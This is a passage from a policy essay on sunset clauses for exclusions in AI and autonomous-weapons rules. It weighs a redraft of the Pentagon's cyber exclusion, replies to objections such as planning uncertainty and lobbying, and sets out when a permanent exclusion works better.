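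The most important choice is what happens under clause 7 if nobody acts. Applying the whole directive from November 2015 might have extended senior review to minor pieces of code, which would have given the deputy secretary a strong reason to postpone the date. The milder default applies only the testing and design rules, much as the 2012 text treated some forms of electronic attack on equipment. This makes the expiry more credible because officials can accept its consequences.

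Clause 9 would have mattered if the deputy secretary had used both postponements, which would have kept the exclusion in force until November 2017. In August 2016, programs in the final of a DARPA contest found and exploited flaws in one another's software without human help. Under clause 9, the under secretary would then have owed a new report by early November.

A later deputy secretary could delete clause 7 by issuing a new version, and no wording in the redraft can prevent that. A statute would protect the clause better, but Scharre's group was not writing one.

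### Could Scharre's group have got it agreed?

The negotiators probably would not have accepted every clause. Clauses 5 and 7 would have started the dispute that Paul Scharre and his colleagues wanted to avoid, because they give cyber units one duty immediately and more later. Research on temporary laws gives little reason to think an end date would have helped. An end date can win over people who oppose an exclusion, but no one in the negotiation is known to have opposed this one.

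Clauses 2, 3 and 8 look achievable. The Department of Defense had already given the under secretary for policy an undated duty to review the directive's guidance, so adding a date and the word "cyberspace" would have changed one sentence and required no work from cyber units. The recorded reason in clause 2 might have been harder to include, because it mentions a disagreement and the directive was public. Officials could have softened it to "the department is still considering how to define these systems".

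This smaller version might have achieved little. British experience suggests that the review could easily have been late, and it might have recommended no change. But whoever reissued the directive in 2023 would have had a document to agree or disagree with. The annual review that NSPM-11 ordered in 2026 is another chance to produce one.

### Objections and replies

Companies and agencies can't plan easily if an exclusion might end. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this gives more certainty in the long run. Drafters can also reduce the uncertainty by preferring fixed dates to triggers and allowing a year between the end of the exclusion and the start of the duties. This won't satisfy someone who has to sign a ten-year contract, but even a permanent exclusion isn't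 completely safe for them, because parliament can repeal it.

Every renewal also gives lobbyists another chance, and lets politicians extract favours from the groups that want the law renewed. But interest groups also have to defend permanent laws against repeal, and Gersen concludes that neither kind of law is inherently more expensive once one counts these "maintenance costs". Very short terms are probably the worst for lobbying, and very long ones bring back the problem of permanence. About three to five years seems sensible for a field that changes as fast as AI, though no study settles the number.

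Reviews may well become a formality, and drafters can only partly prevent this. They can specify the questions a review must answer, require its publication and assign it to an auditor instead of the ministry that benefits from the exclusion, but they cannot make legislators read the result. If legislators are likely to ignore it, drafters have a reason to use a sunset clause, because the exclusion's supporters then lose it unless legislators renew it.

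A good exclusion can also lapse by accident. That might do more harm than the 2003 lapse of the internet tax ban if a hospital or a research laboratory suddenly came under duties it could not meet. Clause 7 of the redraft shows one answer, a mild default with a limited power to postpone. Early warning helps too. Governments can handle expiry dates in bulk: Australia's federal parliament adopted automatic repeal for regulations and similar instruments in 2003, after four states had done so, according to Argument, in *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?*

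Marking an exclusion as provisional is hardest when a negotiator will accept the rule only if the exclusion is permanent. France might have taken that position on the AI Act. There is some precedent for expiry even in defence. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force legislators to debate the army and vote on it in public. But Congress inherited that limit, so the precedent doesn't show that a government would accept a new one.

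Drafters can then offer to make the exclusion permanent if it covers only combat and intelligence operations and suppliers' other products stay under the rule. They can also ask for the reason to be recorded and for a statement that the exclusion implies no judgement. The other side gives up very little by agreeing to either. If it still refuses, a rule with a permanent gap may be better than no rule.

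### When a permanent exclusion is better

An exclusion should not expire if the legislature has no authority over the excluded field, because an end date would imply future rules that the legislature cannot make. American states, for example, have no authority over federal operations, and the EU has none over national intelligence services. A permanent exclusion is justified only for activities that the legislature has no authority to regulate.

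An expiry date can also weaken an exclusion that protects a right against the government. If the AI Act's exemption for pure science ended every five years, a government could threaten not to renew it when researchers published something embarrassing. Laboratories might avoid controversial work in the year before each renewal vote. A permanent exemption with a narrow definition and some safety duties would protect science better than a broad one that must be renewed regularly.

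If another body of law already regulates what the rule excludes, drafters can omit an expiry date and make the exclusion apply only while that law remains in force.

Gersen's analysis also favours permanence when the first decision is likely to be right and new information is unlikely to change it. The Pentagon's exclusion of unguided bombs, listed beside the cyber clause, is a good example. An unguided bomb will not start to select its own targets, so reconsidering that exclusion every three years would waste time officials could spend on the cyber clause.
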